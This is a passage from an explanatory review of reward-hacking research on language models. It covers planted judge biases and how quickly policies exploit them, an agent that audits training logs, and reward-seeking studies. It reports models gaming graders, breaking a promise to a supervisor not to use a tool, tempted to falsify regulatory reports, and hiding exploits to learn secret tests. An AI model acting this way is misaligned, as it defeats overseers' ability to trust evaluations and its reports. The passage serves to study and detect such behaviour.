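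Chance also affects whether a model learns to exploit a judge's errors. In another of Gupta and Joshi's experiments, five of ten otherwise identical runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. One run without a collapse is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe to train against.

### Biases added on purpose

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) planted flaws in the reward rather than tricks in the policy. One judge scored each answer against a rubric. A second judge looked for a particular feature, such as self-praise, and added 0.5 to the score when it found it. Because the two scores were separate, the researchers could see when the policy began to exploit the bonus.

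Qwen3-4B was trained with GRPO on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. Four features were tested on each task, and the policy exploited six of the eight combinations of task and feature.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Exploitation began at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | A particular format | 301 | 0.86 |
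| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Instructions | Phrases of blessing | Not exploited | – |
| Health | Phrases of blessing | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Health | A particular format | Not exploited | – |

An odds ratio above 1 means that, in the first 60 steps, the feature was more common in good answers than in poor ones. On both tasks, the policy exploited features with higher odds ratios sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature along with the good answers it tends to appear in, while a feature that tends to appear in poor answers must first overcome their lower scores. This rests on six runs, but the order stayed the same when the team changed the size of the bonus.

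Every feature earned the same bonus, so a ranking based only on the judge could not have predicted these differences in timing. The differences must come from what the policy writes and how well it does at the task. The researchers think the two unexploited features were too rare in that kind of answer, which fits an explanation based on exposure.

The policy's skill at producing a feature affected how quickly that feature spread. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the required format only 66% of the time, but produced the other three features at least 95% of the time. In the run that rewarded the format, the share of high-scoring answers using it took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%. In every other exploited run, the feature's share grew by at least 40% within 100 steps.

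Self-praise took the longest to appear and did the most harm. The model started at 42.8 on HealthBench. Training on health questions raised its score to 47.4 without any bonus, but lowered it to 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise. On a test of instruction-following, the score rose from 31.7 to 33.3 without a bonus and fell to 23.7 with the self-praise bonus. On both tasks, the problem appeared only after 400 steps, so a developer who stopped monitoring by then would have missed it.

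### An agent that audits the training logs

Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent to find the moment when exploitation began. Their agent reads prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores from throughout training, but doesn't know which bonus the researchers added. It works in stages:

1. It compares early answers with late ones and looks for changes.
2. It forms a hypothesis, such as that the policy has started to praise itself, and writes code to count how often this happens.
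3. It narrows down the step at which the count began to rise.
4. It checks high-scoring answers from around that step and reports the evidence, or raises no alarm if the hypothesis fails.

Using Qwen3.5-plus, the agent detected exploitation in all six runs, and its estimate of when exploitation began was off by an average of 20 steps. Most of that error came from the run with the format bonus, where it reported step 383 instead of 301. Exploitation grew so gradually in that run that the researchers considered any step from 301 to 443 reasonable. General coding agents also detected exploitation in every run, but their average error was 33 to 70 steps. Two simpler monitors that looked at each step separately missed the exploitation in all three runs on health questions.

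This audit doesn't need a panel of frontier judges to rescore the answers, unlike the exploitation rate that Mahmoud and colleagues measured. It relies on a change over time, so it is well suited to catching tricks of style. The comparison covered only runs with exploitation, so it gives no false-alarm rate. Each run also had only one planted bias, while real judges have many at once.

### Models that act on what the grader rewards

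In most of these experiments, the policy finds a trick more or less by accident. For example, it writes a lone bracket, the judge accepts it, and training makes that output more common. A more capable model can predict what its grader is likely to reward and aim for that from the start.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, March 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about how a task was rewarded, graded or monitored as training for capabilities went on. A critical reply on the forum LessWrong, *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, quotes the researchers' statements that such reasoning isn't harmful in itself and that successful reward hacking stayed very rare over the same period.

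Reasoning of this kind may have no effect on what a model does, and a model may also act on beliefs about its grader that it never writes down. In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore measured behaviour. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its actions depend on what it believes the grader rewards. Their test works as follows:

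1. They generate thousands of articles, memos and other documents. Some describe what the grader rewards, and others describe what OpenAI's leadership wants, which is the opposite.
2. They fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents in which the two preferences are swapped.
3. They give both copies the same task and compare what they do.

In one task, the agent has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, but then needs that tool to finish the work. The table shows how often an early and a late checkpoint from a training run for o3 broke the promise.

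| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Told the reverse | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke the promise in most attempts even before it saw any documents. Its behavior barely changed when it learned that the grader rewards finishing, but it kept its word when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. Its honesty therefore depended heavily on what it expected to score well. The same pattern appeared in a task that tempted the agent to falsify regulatory reports.

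Højmark and colleagues also used harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 coding tests, the models' tendency to side with the grader grew over four checkpoints, while their choices between users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed much less. The growth was clear in two of the four main tests and uncertain in the other two. The checkpoints came from a version of o3's training that focused on capabilities and left out safety training, so the results don't apply to the o3 that people used.

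Models trained to reward hack shifted further towards the grader's preference. On one coding choice, the ordinary gpt-oss-120b shifted by 33 points on average, and a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86. The same comparison for Kimi K2.5 gave shifts of 2 and 15 points, so the effect varies a lot between models.

A model that thinks about its grader is a problem for the exposure method. It may devise a trick specific to that grader, which a list of known tricks would not include. It also wouldn't need hundreds of lucky rewards before using the trick regularly.

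There is evidence of such behavior in newer models too. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. According to Højmark and colleagues, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent setup. Gupta and Joshi cite a separate test of 13 frontier models using tools, in which the share of attempts that exploited the grader ranged from 0% to 22.3%.

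Anthropic's published measurements concern awareness of grading, not cheating. In about 5% of sampled training attempts, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of this awareness even though neither the prompt nor the model's written output mentioned grading. Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished tasks that were easier to exploit from those that were harder to exploit, and this distinction grew during training. Suppressing its internal representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its training reward.
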